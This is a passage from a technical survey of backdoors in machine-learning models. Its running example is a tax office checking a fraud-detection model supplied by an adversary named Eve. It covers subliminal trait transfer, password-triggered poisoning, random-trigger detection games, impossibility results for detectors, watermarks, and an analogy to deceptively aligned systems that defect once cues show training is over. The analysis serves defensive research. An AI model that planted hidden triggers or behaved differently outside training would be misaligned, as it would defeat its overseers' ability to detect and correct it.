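| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

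A different starting point greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. In the third row, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The typical increase was small, but the largest was 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so an ordinary distillation might transfer less.

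In Pythia, much of the signal was in how often the teacher chose each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, and the students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect. A person reading the lists one by one would not notice this bias.

Transfer also depends on the training signal. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, transfer between different models was more consistent, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher gives extra probability to its favorite animal even in text that never mentions animals. When students learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, they picked up much less of the trait once Tang and colleagues excluded animal names. A defender who copies only the teacher's final answers would avoid this route,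 but the student would need more training.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass most consistently between copies of the same model, but can pass between different models when the queries cover a broad range of subjects. This is a problem when distilling a general-purpose language model, because that requires broad queries.

A general preference shows up whenever its subject arises, so it isn't a backdoor. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapted subliminal learning to plant behavior that a password triggers, and the attack worked regardless of which model produced the data and which trained on it. The adversary in that attack tampers with the training data, whereas in distillation the defender chooses the queries, so the attack shows most clearly that the office shouldn't let Eve supply the queries.

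### Whether relearning would recreate the behavior

If learning produced a hidden behavior, learning again might reproduce it. For poisoned data this is close to a theorem. Kaneko observes that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule through labels is a learner for that rule. Rerunning it on a similar sample with the same kind of labels will therefore install approximately the same rule. Suppose Eve tampered with a public archive of old filings by marking every whitelisted person's filing as honest. If the office threw away her model and trained a new one on the archive, the new model would learn the whitelist too.

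Independent data are a good defense in this case. The office could audit a fresh random sample of filings and train the new model on the results, without Eve's false labels. Distillation on ordinary filings would also work if the whitelisted people were rare enough to be missing from the queries. A different starting point wouldn't help by itself, because any model capable of learning the whitelist would learn it from the archive.

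Deceptive alignment is a harder case because it can arise without false labels, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that relearning would help. If a system cooperates only when it appears to be in training, and learned to do so because that earned the highest reward, new data collected in the same way would reward the same strategy, even if the data came from an independent source.

Distillation changes the training process, because the student is scored on how well it imitates the suspect model's answers, not on the original reward. But if every query looks like training, a student that always cooperates and one that cooperates only in training will give the same answers, so the data can't determine which one distillation produces. That depends on which rule the student's starting weights and training method favor.

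A student that starts from the suspect model's weights already contains the conditional rule, while one that starts from random weights would have to learn it from scratch, without the reward that originally encouraged it. This is a reason to expect that starting from random weights would help, but the evidence from subliminal learning is indirect. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colors. A strategy that depends on recognizing when the model is being trained might pass to a new model more easily than those preferences, or not at all.

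## Who chooses the trigger

The tax office can win the random-trigger game because Eve has to commit to an honest model before the trigger is chosen at random. ARC explains that if she could choose the trigger herself, she could take two models that disagree on only a few filings and use either one as the honest model and the other as the backdoored one. The office couldn't tell from the models which one was honest.

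### One exempt taxpayer

Christiano and colleagues show with a small example that the order of moves matters even when the trigger is random. Each function in their class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose there are a million equally likely filings, and each model exempts exactly one from review.

Under the actual rules, Eve first chooses an honest model, say one that exempts Bob. A random draw then makes Ann's filing the trigger. The honest model flags Ann, so Eve has to switch to the only model in the class that exempts her. The office therefore receives a model together with the one filing it exempts, which would be very unlikely if the model were honest. An office that rejects every exemption loses only one game in a million.

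If Eve sees the trigger, Ann's filing, before she chooses either model, she can have the honest model exempt Ann and the backdoored model exempt Bob, whom she picks at random. The office receives either the honest model with a random filing or the backdoored model with Ann's filing. In both cases the model exempts one random person and the filing comes from someone unrelated, so the office can only guess. For Ann, the backdoor removes an exemption instead of adding one, and the office can't tell from the backdoored model that the exemption ever existed. Christiano and colleagues adjust the attack slightly for the rare case in which both random choices fall on the same person.

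The class has VC dimension 1, because it can label any single filing either way but can't exempt two at once. Eve's change affects two filings in a million, so the theorem for the original game would limit the office's failures to 0.003%. With the new order of moves, the office fails half the time. Relearning doesn't help, since a student trained on a small sample from either model would probably learn to flag everyone, and so give Ann the same label as the backdoored model does.

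### Two frameworks with opposite roles

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues point out an "interesting inversion" between this game and their framework. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the data distribution and the honest function, but the trigger is chosen at random. In Goldwasser and colleagues' framework, nature chooses the distribution, including the true labels, and the attacker chooses the input.

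They can allow this partly because the possible true rules in their theorems are far apart. For example, two different yes/no rules of degree log₂ n disagree on at least 1/n of all forms, which is about 0.8% when a form has 128 boxes. If Eve's model is wrong on fewer than half that many forms, only one rule of this kind is that close to it, so no second rule could swap places with the true one.

They also require only a canonical answer, which need not be the honest one. In the example with one exempt taxpayer, a mitigator could flag everyone, and Eve would then have no influence over its answer on Ann's filing.

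The random-trigger game best fits a whitelist whose members come to Eve for reasons unrelated to their filings. Real customers are unlikely to be a random sample of taxpayers, but the proof still works with some bias. Suppose the trigger is at most k times as likely as an ordinary filing to fall in any given set of filings. The part of the failure bound that depends on the predictor then rises from 3d/m to (2k + 1)d/m. If Eve's customers are a random sample from a group that submits 1% of filings, k is 100. With VC dimension 10 and ε = 0.00001, the bound rises from 0.15% to about 10%.

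This calculation gives no useful bound for the paid service because each altered filing contains a signature that almost never occurs by chance, which makes k extremely large. The framework from Goldwasser and colleagues fits this threat better because its guarantee covers every input, however Eve constructs it. But it requires clean data, and labels that follow a suitable pattern. If Eve can also tamper with the data, neither framework's guarantee applies as it stands.

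### Triggers that are already in the data

Data poisoning lets the attacker influence both the data and the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model toward labeling it "cat". An unaltered collection in which cats happened to wear hats could have the same effect. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data.

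*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports that normally trained models contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Anyone can search for a natural trigger to use, whereas the planted cryptographic triggers described in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues require a secret key. This difference matters to Eve's business, but it doesn't help an office search a dataset for suspicious patterns.

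Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defenses rely on assumptions, which an attacker may be able to violate.

| What the defense assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows this makes them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker poisons images without changing their labels |
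| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k other examples with that feature are in its training set. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

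the improvement from one more example. A working backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger without poisoned examples and responds reliably with enough of them. If some natural feature is stronger, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would make a better trigger, so a defense has no reason to flag the planted one instead. This is reasonable if the attacker would be satisfied with any trigger, but a natural feature is of no use to Eve if she has promised to whitelist particular people.

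To apply the idea, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. From these models they estimated how much each training image affected the models' answers on every other image, and looked for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. Under their assumptions, an exact search provably finds the poisoned images, but it is too slow, so they used an approximate search.

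They tested eight poisoning attacks that had reduced accuracy on images with the trigger to between 11% and 76%. Removing the most suspicious images and retraining raised this accuracy to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

The assumption initially failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Even half the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the dataset solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at images they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

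### No universal detector

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, and *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem. In its setting, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of the training examples with examples from a distribution the attacker chooses. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and has to decide whether the replacement happened.

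Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack for which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, and even if the rules require the clean and poisoned distributions to be almost completely different.

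To see why, suppose there is a large but finite number of possible examples, and clean examples are spread evenly over all of them. Eve secretly picks a thousandth of the possibilities and draws her examples only from those. The office doesn't know which ones she picked, so her examples look like ordinary random draws until some repeat. That takes roughly as many draws as the square root of the number of possibilities she picked, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

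To guarantee an error rate of 10% under these conditions, a detector needs at least 100,000 training examples for a small table of heart disease records and more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For a tax form with 100 yes/no boxes and a yes/no label, the same formula gives about 64 trillion filings.

The theorem doesn't require the poisoned examples to give the attacker any control over the model, but Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which the poisoning does. The detector projects 150 data points onto one direction and tests whether the projected values have the expected distribution. The attacker, who knows the direction, moves about half of the points and reverses their labels in a way that preserves this distribution. The data pass the test, but the trained classifier has a different decision boundary.

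The impossibility result extends to input-level detection, but it doesn't contradict the positive theorem of Christiano and colleagues. Pichler and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger distribution and put no limit on the complexity of the honest labels, whereas the random-trigger game draws triggers from D and restricts the models to a class with limited VC dimension.

Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal detector "an exercise in futility" and conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack. They accept that detection can work in specific settings. Real photographs are far from evenly spread over all possible pixel patterns, so the enormous sample sizes show how much data a detector needs if it assumes nothing, and don't show how hard it is to catch a typical attack.

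### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In the analogy, the training process takes the place of the attacker, and D is the distribution of training inputs. f is a system that cooperates everywhere, f* is the deceptive system, and x* is an input with clues that training is over. ARC calls x* a defection trigger.

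ARC explains that an adversary without constraints would always win, but that any particular constraint may not describe training realistically. The real difference between f and f* lies in how the deceptive system reasons about whether it is in training. This is hard to express as a rule of a game, so the game uses a random choice of x* as a simple substitute.

Christiano and colleagues identify this substitute as the flaw in the analogy. A defection trigger arises from the model's architecture and training data, so it is neither random nor picked by an outsider. For example, a system might defect when it reads about an event that happened after its developers collected the training data. No training input mentions the event, so the trigger has probability zero under D, and the referee in the game would never draw it.

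ARC therefore thinks relearning with a vote exploits the flaw, because it relies on samples too small to include a random trigger. The gap is clearer in the Boltzmann strategy, which weights functions only by the defender's prior and their distance from the suspect function. If f and f* agree on every input that D can produce, every function is equally far from both. The defender then draws from the same distribution whether or not the original system was deceptive.

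This removes the original system's influence, but the function drawn may itself defect on x*, depending on how much weight the prior gives to deceptive functions that behave well in training. In the game, the functions near f are unlikely to be mostly wrong about x* because the trigger is random, but they could be mostly wrong about a defection trigger. ARC worries that many methods of favoring "normal" functions would also favor deception, because strategies that pursue goals may be deeper and more general than the alternatives.

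The framework from Goldwasser and colleagues has a similar gap, even though it allows any trigger. The defender has to trust the canonical distribution, which may come from an honest training run, but with deceptive alignment the developer can't trust an honest training run.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defenses, but the proof for their own mechanistic defense, a depth check for decision trees, also depends on a random trigger. An attacker who could choose x* first could start with an honest tree that is deep at x* and replace it with one that is shallow there, and the check would accept the replacement. A defense against deceptive alignment would need evidence that the mechanism it looks for causes defection.

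The impossibility results apply only to the worst case, and ARC still thinks some form of regularization might work in practice. It also suggests variants of the game. In one, the attacker can choose any trigger that meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This condition might represent the careful reasoning a deceptive system needs to work out whether it is still in training. Another variant limits the attacker's computing power. A third requires the honest function to be learned from a dataset, and becomes ordinary data poisoning if the attacker can alter part of that dataset.

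## What the defender can see, query and compute

A tax office that can only query Eve's model is in a weaker position than one that also has her weights, audited filings and a record of how she trained the model. The table compares the main theorems by what the defender has. The entries list what the proof allows the defender to have when the attacker wins, and what the defender's strategy uses when the defender wins.

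| Result | Winner | Computing power | Access to the model | Clean labeled samples | Knowledge of how the model was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signature backdoor | Attacker | Polynomial time | Queries | Polynomially many | The public key, but not the signing key |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), Fourier features | Attacker | Polynomial time | Full | The training data | The random numbers, but not the secret vector |
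| Kalavasis and colleagues, obfuscated networks | Attacker | Polynomial time | Full | Polynomially many | The procedure, but none of its secrets |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, compressing first layer | Attacker | Unlimited | Full | Any number | The procedure, but not the secret vector |
| Christiano and colleagues, Boolean circuits | Attacker | Polynomial time | Full | None | The attacker's method, but not the key |
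| Christiano and colleagues, small VC dimension | Defender | Unlimited | Answers on random inputs | None | None |
| Christiano and colleagues, efficiently learnable classes | Defender | Polynomial time | Answers on random inputs | None | None |
| Christiano and colleagues, decision trees | Defender | One run of the tree | Full | None | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), Fourier-heavy labels | Defender | Polynomial time | Chosen queries | Polynomially many | None |
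| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), linear or polynomial labels | Defender | Polynomial time | Chosen queries | None, except to check accuracy | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), linear labels without bias | Defender | Polynomial time | Chosen queries | Some | None |

### Computing power

Several of the attacks work only against efficient defenders. With unlimited time, the office could run an obfuscated network on every possible input and find the ones that contain Eve's password. It could also search for the secret vector behind the Fourier-feature backdoor, provided the network has enough hidden units. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a polynomial number of the doctored vectors contain enough information to reveal the pattern, though no one knows an efficient way to extract it. In the random-trigger game on circuits, a defender with unlimited time can use the voting strategy.

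Unlimited time doesn't help against the signature backdoor if the office can make only a moderate number of queries and doesn't know the public key. The office learns nothing about Eve's keys from the model's answers until a query contains a valid signature, so it has to guess one, and each guess has a negligible chance of success.

Other results hold however much computing power the defender has, because the defender lacks information. They include the limit set by the VC dimension in the random-trigger game and the limit on mitigation when labels follow no pattern. The growth of errors with polynomial labels is also unavoidable, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that clean samples don't prevent it. Even defenders with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in a compressing layer, although its key is useful only against efficient defenders.

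A faster computer would help the office very little against the cryptographic attacks, because Eve chooses the length of the password and each extra bit doubles the number of passwords to try.

### Chosen queries

Suppose a form has 1,000 yes/no boxes, and the true rule flags it if an odd number of the boxes on a secret list are ticked. If the labels had no errors, the office could find the list from slightly more than 1,000 random labeled forms by solving linear equations. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the equations contradict one another. The office could try using only 1,000 forms, but the chance that all their labels are right is about one in 10⁴⁶. Faster methods exist, but none is known to be efficient, and cryptographers often make the "learning parity with noise" assumption, which is that no efficient method exists.

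With Eve's model, the problem is easy even if the model is only 90% accurate. To test a box, the office queries the model on a random form, changes that box, and queries it again. The correct answers differ if the box is on the list and match if it isn't. Each form in the pair is uniformly random by itself, so at least 80% of pairs get two correct answers, wherever Eve put her errors. If the office tests each box with 77 pairs and takes the majority result, it finds the entire list with more than 99.9% probability, using 154,000 queries.

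Goldwasser and colleagues cite the parity assumption as a reason to expect that mitigation can be easier than learning for particular input distributions. Feldman's theorem rules out such an advantage only for methods that must work on every distribution.

A defender who holds the model can always make such queries by running it, as Christiano and colleagues point out for decision trees. If Eve keeps the model on her own server, the office depends on her to answer honestly. The theorems treat f* as a fixed function, but a server could give different answers to different customers or change its answers over time.

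The parity test also relies on every combination of ticked boxes being a plausible form. On real tax forms, changing one box could produce an impossible filing, such as one that reports a spouse's income but no spouse. Eve could corrupt the answers on all such filings without causing any errors on real ones.

The depth check for decision trees is the only winning strategy in the table that reads the model's internal structure. The others would work equally well on an obfuscated model, but they don't use anything the office could learn from the weights.

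### Clean labeled samples

In the random-trigger game, all the defender's labels come from the suspect model. If they came from the true rule instead, the defender could predict the honest answer on x* from unspoiled samples, and ε would no longer matter. For a class with VC dimension 10 and ε = 1%, an attacker can make any defender without clean labels fail at least 4.5% of the time. With about 100,000 clean filings, the predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth would fail at most 0.01% of the time, though an office that could afford that many audits might not need Eve's model.

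Clean samples don't help for some classes. In the circuit attack, the honest and backdoored models differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ. A random clean sample almost certainly misses that input, so it gives the office a label it could have obtained by running Eve's model. A clean label for x* itself would show whether the model mislabels it, but the office can get that label only by auditing the filing that the model was supposed to screen.

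The mitigator for Fourier-heavy labels estimates the coefficients from clean samples. For yes/no labels, a short calculation shows that the office could estimate them from Eve's model instead. If her model differs from a τ-heavy rule on a share ε of forms, each coefficient moves by at most 2ε. The rule has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients, so their total on any form moves by at most

2ε/τ².

The correct total is always +1 or −1, so the verdict is correct on every form as long as this quantity is below 1 and the list is right. For the rule that flags a form when at least two of three boxes are ticked, a model with 1% of its answers wrong moves the total by at most 0.08. The estimates also contain sampling error, which the office can reduce with more queries.

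When the model outputs a number, such as an amount of unpaid tax, it has no final yes/no step that could cancel Eve's small changes. Clean samples are therefore more useful, and the improved mitigator for linear labels needs them to remove her average bias.

### The value of the secret key

None of the winning strategies in the table uses knowledge of how the model was made, although such knowledge could defeat some of the strongest attacks. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the circuit attack, a defender with the original, unpunctured key K could easily detect the trigger by computing the honest answer F_K(x*) and comparing it with the model's.

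Eve might supply a different key that gives nearly the same function but reproduces the false answer on x*. To prevent this, the office could require her to commit to a key before anyone knows the trigger. It could then check that the key reproduces her model's answers on random filings.

The Fourier-feature backdoor is also easy to confirm with its key. The office would take the inner product of the secret vector s with each hidden unit's vector g and check whether the results cluster around half-integers. In an honest network, each result has about a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer. With 100 units, the chance that all the results do is about one in 10¹⁷⁰.

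By contrast, seeing the random numbers Eve used would not help, because the office needs to know how she chose them. Asking for her key wouldn't tell the office either, because a dishonest firm can claim to have no key, just as an honest firm would.

### Certified randomness

The office can rule out the Fourier-feature attack by making sure that Eve didn't choose the random numbers. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate the numbers with a coin-flipping protocol.

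In a simple protocol of this kind, each server chooses a random string and publishes a commitment, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, producing a 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before it revealed its string. A dishonest server could still block an unfavorable result by refusing to reveal its string, so the protocol also needs a rule for that case.

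The office can block the attacks on Fourier features and compressing layers without a cryptographic proof that Eve sampled the random layer honestly. That layer stays frozen during training, so the office can generate it from its own random numbers and check that Eve's finished model contains the same weights. For a matrix that compresses a million inputs to a hundred, this means generating and comparing 100 million numbers, which is trivial compared with training a large model. Eve might still tamper with the trained layers in some other way.

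When training changes every layer, the office can't find the original random numbers in the finished weights, so it needs evidence about the whole training run.

### Verified and reproducible training

Repeating the run gives the most direct evidence. Eve would provide her code, data and random numbers, and the office would check whether they produce the same model. This takes about as much computation as the original training, so it makes little sense for a client who is buying computing power. It would be more practical for an auditor whose results many clients could use.

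Repeating only part of the run takes less compute but gives weaker evidence. Suppose Eve saves the weights at 1,000 points during training, and the office repeats 50 randomly chosen stages between saves. This takes about 5% of the compute of a full run. If Eve tampered with only one stage, the office has about a 5% chance of choosing it. The office could also look for unusually large changes in the weights, but Eve could spread her changes over many stages.

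Repeating the training run exactly is also difficult. Parallel processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding, so a repeat may produce slightly different weights even without tampering. The office would have to tolerate small discrepancies, which might leave room for a backdoor that needs only small changes to the weights.

In verified delegation of computing, the provider proves that it trained the model as agreed, and the client can check the proof with much less computation than the training took. A cheating provider would fail the check with high probability. Goldwasser and colleagues list several lines of research on such proofs. The main drawback is that the provider must do extra work.

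Obfuscation would add to that work, because the firm would have to prove, without revealing its trained network, that the obfuscated version is that network with nothing added. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, could do this in principle.

Even a perfect proof shows only that Eve followed the agreed procedure. It doesn't protect against poisoned data or a procedure that itself makes a system deceptive. Goldwasser and colleagues leave to future work the case where the provider also supplies the expertise.

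### Games that reveal the construction

A training record may still help a defender who doesn't trust the training procedure. Christiano and colleagues call for games in which the defender learns more about how the attacker constructed the function. ARC suggests giving the defender a step-by-step record of the attacker's computation, called a computational trace. This would represent a developer who can watch the whole training process. ARC thinks it might make input-level detection feasible even against attacks that otherwise defeat every efficient defender.

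A complete trace would make the circuit attack easy to catch, since it would contain K and show the attacker puncturing the key at x*. But an attacker might start the game with an obfuscated program that already contained the secrets and use it to produce the backdoored model. The trace would then show the program running but might not reveal what it was doing, so the rules would have to specify where the trace begins.

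A developer who trains a model from random weights can keep a record of training from the start. But for a large training run this record is enormous, and nothing in it identifies the part that explains a hidden behavior, so the developer needs a short explanation that it can check.

ARC's computational no-coincidence principle, a conjecture published in 2025, concerns whether short explanations of this kind exist. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have a reason. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Of the possible inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, about 2ⁿ of these should produce outputs that also end in n zeros, which is about a million when n = 20, so it would be an extraordinary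 coincidence if none did.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a hint of moderate length. For every circuit with this coincidence, some hint makes the checker accept, while for at least 99% of random circuits no hint does. The checker may therefore accept a few circuits without the coincidence. A checker that never made this mistake would amount to a system of short proofs that most theorists doubt exists.

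Like Eve's key, the hint may be easy to check but hard to find. Even if the conjecture is true, a defender who has only the finished circuit might have no efficient way to find the hint. A developer might have a better chance by building up an explanation during training, while it can still see how each part of the model develops.

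## Watermarks as backdoors that the owner wants to keep

The party that plants a backdoor is sometimes honest. Suppose Eve sells the tax office a sound fraud-detection model, and a rival firm gets a copy and sells it as its own. Similar accuracy wouldn't prove the theft, because any good fraud model gives similar verdicts. Eve could prove it if her model gave strange answers to a few inputs that only she knew. This hidden behavior is called a watermark, and she wants it to survive whatever the rival does to the model. The rival is in the position of a defender trying to remove a backdoor, so research on watermarks is also research on whether hidden behavior can survive attempts to remove it.

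### Proving ownership with secret triggers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses backdoors to watermark image classifiers. The owner picks 100 abstract images, gives each a random label such as "automobile", and adds two of them to every batch of training images until the model has memorized the labels. Before releasing the model, she publishes a cryptographic commitment to each image and label. In a dispute, she opens the commitments, and a judge checks whether the suspect model gives the images the committed labels.

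On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the watermarked model matched all 100 random labels, while an unmarked model matched 7. Ordinary accuracy was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without it. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each random label, the probability that it matches at least 90 of them is below one in 10⁷⁷.

The owner has to publish the commitments in advance. Otherwise anyone could feed random images to someone else's model, write down its answers, and claim to have planted them. Opening the commitments also lets a thief remove the watermark by training the model to label the revealed images differently. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets of images and revealing one per dispute, or using a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the images secret. They left a practical version of that proof to future work.

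### The owner's demands and the attacker's goals

| Owner's demand | Meaning | Attacker's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved function | The marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one | A small ε |
| Unremovable | Nobody can cheaply erase the mark and keep the model accurate | A backdoor that survives mitigation |
| Unforgeable | Nobody can use the owner's published commitments to claim a model | Non-replicability: seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones |
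| Undetectable | Nobody can tell the test inputs from ordinary ones | Triggers that escape input-level detection |
| No false claims | Nobody can prepare a key that matches models he has never seen | None |

Adi and colleagues require all of these except undetectability. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* adds that requirement because a thief who recognizes the test inputs can treat them differently.

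Making a watermark undetectable doesn't guarantee that it is hard to remove, since simple methods similar to randomized smoothing can remove some undetectable watermarks. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) argues that encrypting the message in an image watermark doesn't make it secure, because an attacker can break the watermark without learning the secret. Designers still borrow from cryptographic backdoors. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a watermark for AI agents, borrows the idea of a secret key that controls a model's behavior from the 2022 work of Goldwasser and colleagues, but doesn't use their constructions, which were made for classifiers.

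### How hard watermarks are to remove

The theorem of Adi and colleagues assumes a "strong" backdoor, and much of its conclusion is already in the definition of that term. A backdoor is strong if any procedure that removes it in a given time, without reducing accuracy, could also turn an arbitrary useless model into an accurate one in the same time, so removing it is no easier than training from scratch. Adi and colleagues don't prove that any trained backdoor is strong.

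They tested it with four kinds of fine-tuning instead. Watermarks trained in from the start survived better than those added to a finished model. When they retrained a marked CIFAR-10 model on a different set of photographs, it still gave 72% of the secret labels. A marked ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 gave only 24%. But with 1,000 possible labels, the chance that an unrelated model would match 24 out of 100 secret labels is below one in 10⁴⁹, so a judge who used statistics would still have overwhelming evidence.

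Later watermarks reportedly survive as well or better. *ComMark* (2025) kept a 98.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning and more than 95% after 90% pruning, while competing watermarks fell below 50% after the same pruning. The statistical test of ownership for *ArmSSL* (2026), a watermark for general-purpose image encoders, stayed significant at the 5% level after every layer was fine-tuned.

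These figures come from the watermarks' designers, who want the hidden behavior to survive. Designers of backdoor defenses, who want to remove it, can also report success with fine-tuning, because the effect of fine-tuning varies so much between planted behaviors. *SEW* (2026) sets a harder test by assuming a thief who holds the weights, can change them freely, and knows that the model contains a watermark.

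An owner might want proof that no small change to the weights could erase her watermark, but questions about altered weights are hard to answer exactly. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that deciding whether some small change to the weights produces a specified behavior is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks whose units output only weighted sums of their inputs. This is a worst-case result, so particular watermarks might be easier to certify.

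### Mitigators erase watermarks too

A secure mitigator, in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues, outputs a model with almost the same distribution whichever accurate model it started from. Let p be the probability that a canonical model passes Eve's ownership test, and let Δ be the total variation distance between the cleaned model and a canonical one. The cleaned model then passes with probability at most

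p + Δ.

Δ is negligible by the definition of security. The other term, p, must also be small, because a canonical model is not derived from Eve's model, and a large p would lead her to accuse innocent firms.

Anyone with the clean samples and computing time that such a mitigator needs can therefore remove watermarks of this kind on the tasks it covers. In the majority-rule example, Eve could mark her model with wrong answers on a thousand secret forms, and the cleaned model would contain none of those wrong answers. Conversely, a proof that a watermark for some task can't be removed within a given budget of samples and computing time would rule out a secure mitigator for that task within the same budget.

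A watermark may survive a looser mitigator. For example, the basic local mitigator for linear labels leaves Eve some control within its margin δ, so she might be able to hide a watermark in a pattern of small shifts.

Distillation can also remove a watermark, because the ordinary queries used to train the student may not include the secret inputs. Some owners respond by entangling the watermark with features that the model needs for its ordinary task, so that a copy trained on its outputs inherits both. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports that existing removal methods largely fail against entangled watermarks, and presents a new attack designed to remove them. An attacker could entangle a malicious backdoor in the same way, but this would change the model's behavior on ordinary inputs.

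### Watermark, defense or transferable attack

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* contains a theorem that connects the two sides. It covers every classification task that somebody can learn to error ε within a set computing budget, and states that at least one of three things exists:

- **Watermark.** Eve produces an accurate model and a batch of test inputs. A rival who has her model but little computing time gets more than a share 2ε of the answers wrong, and can't tell the batch from random inputs. Somebody who trains independently, with Eve's larger budget, gets at most 2ε wrong.
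- **Adversarial defense.** The rival trains an accurate model and shows it to Eve, who sends back a batch of inputs. The rival raises an alarm if the batch makes the model wrong on more than a share 7ε, but not if the inputs are random.
- **Transferable attack.** Eve produces a batch that looks random but makes every rival with a similar budget fail, whatever model the rival uses.

The proof sets up a game in which the rival receives Eve's model and a batch of inputs that is either Eve's or random, depending on a coin toss. If the batch is Eve's, the rival wins by answering mostly correctly or by raising an alarm. If it is random, the rival must answer mostly correctly and raise no alarm. Each side has a best way to randomize among its strategies, by von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games.

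If the rival's best strategy wins often enough, it can serve as a defense. The rival trains a model, runs the strategy on whatever Eve sends, and raises an alarm if the strategy raises one or if the strategy's answers differ too much from the model's. If the rival doesn't win often enough, Eve has inputs that a fast rival can neither answer nor recognize. These inputs form a watermark if someone who trained a model independently can answer them, because Eve can then use them to distinguish copies from independent models. If that person also fails, the inputs are a transferable attack.

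Each party's time limit must allow for randomized strategies. Suppose each strategy in the game is a circuit with s gates. The best randomized strategy might mix exponentially many circuits, but mixing about s · log s of them does nearly as well. A single circuit containing all of these has roughly s² gates. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* concludes, as a rule of thumb, that a defender with time about T² can build a defense against an attacker with time T, if such a defense exists.

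The guarantees are weak, however. The theorem's defense may raise a false alarm on up to 46% of random batches and miss up to 46% of attacks, while tossing a coin would keep both rates at or below 50%. Its watermark lets a fast rival pass as innocent with probability up to 79%, compared with at least 87.5% for an independent model. The defense also protects batches rather than single inputs. With ε = 1%, it may accept a batch of 1,000 filings with 70 wrong answers, so one whitelisted taxpayer would get through.

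When the true rule comes from a class of bounded VC dimension, there is a much better defense, though it still protects only batches. It fails with probability at most ε even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and it is efficient if the defender can efficiently find a rule that fits a sample.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also describes a class with a watermark, but the proof appears to have a gap. In the tax example, d of 100d² taxpayers would be exempt, and Eve would mark her model by making it flag a few exempt people from her own data. A fast thief wouldn't know that they were exempt. But an independent firm almost certainly wouldn't have those people in its data either, so its model would probably flag them too and fail the ownership test.

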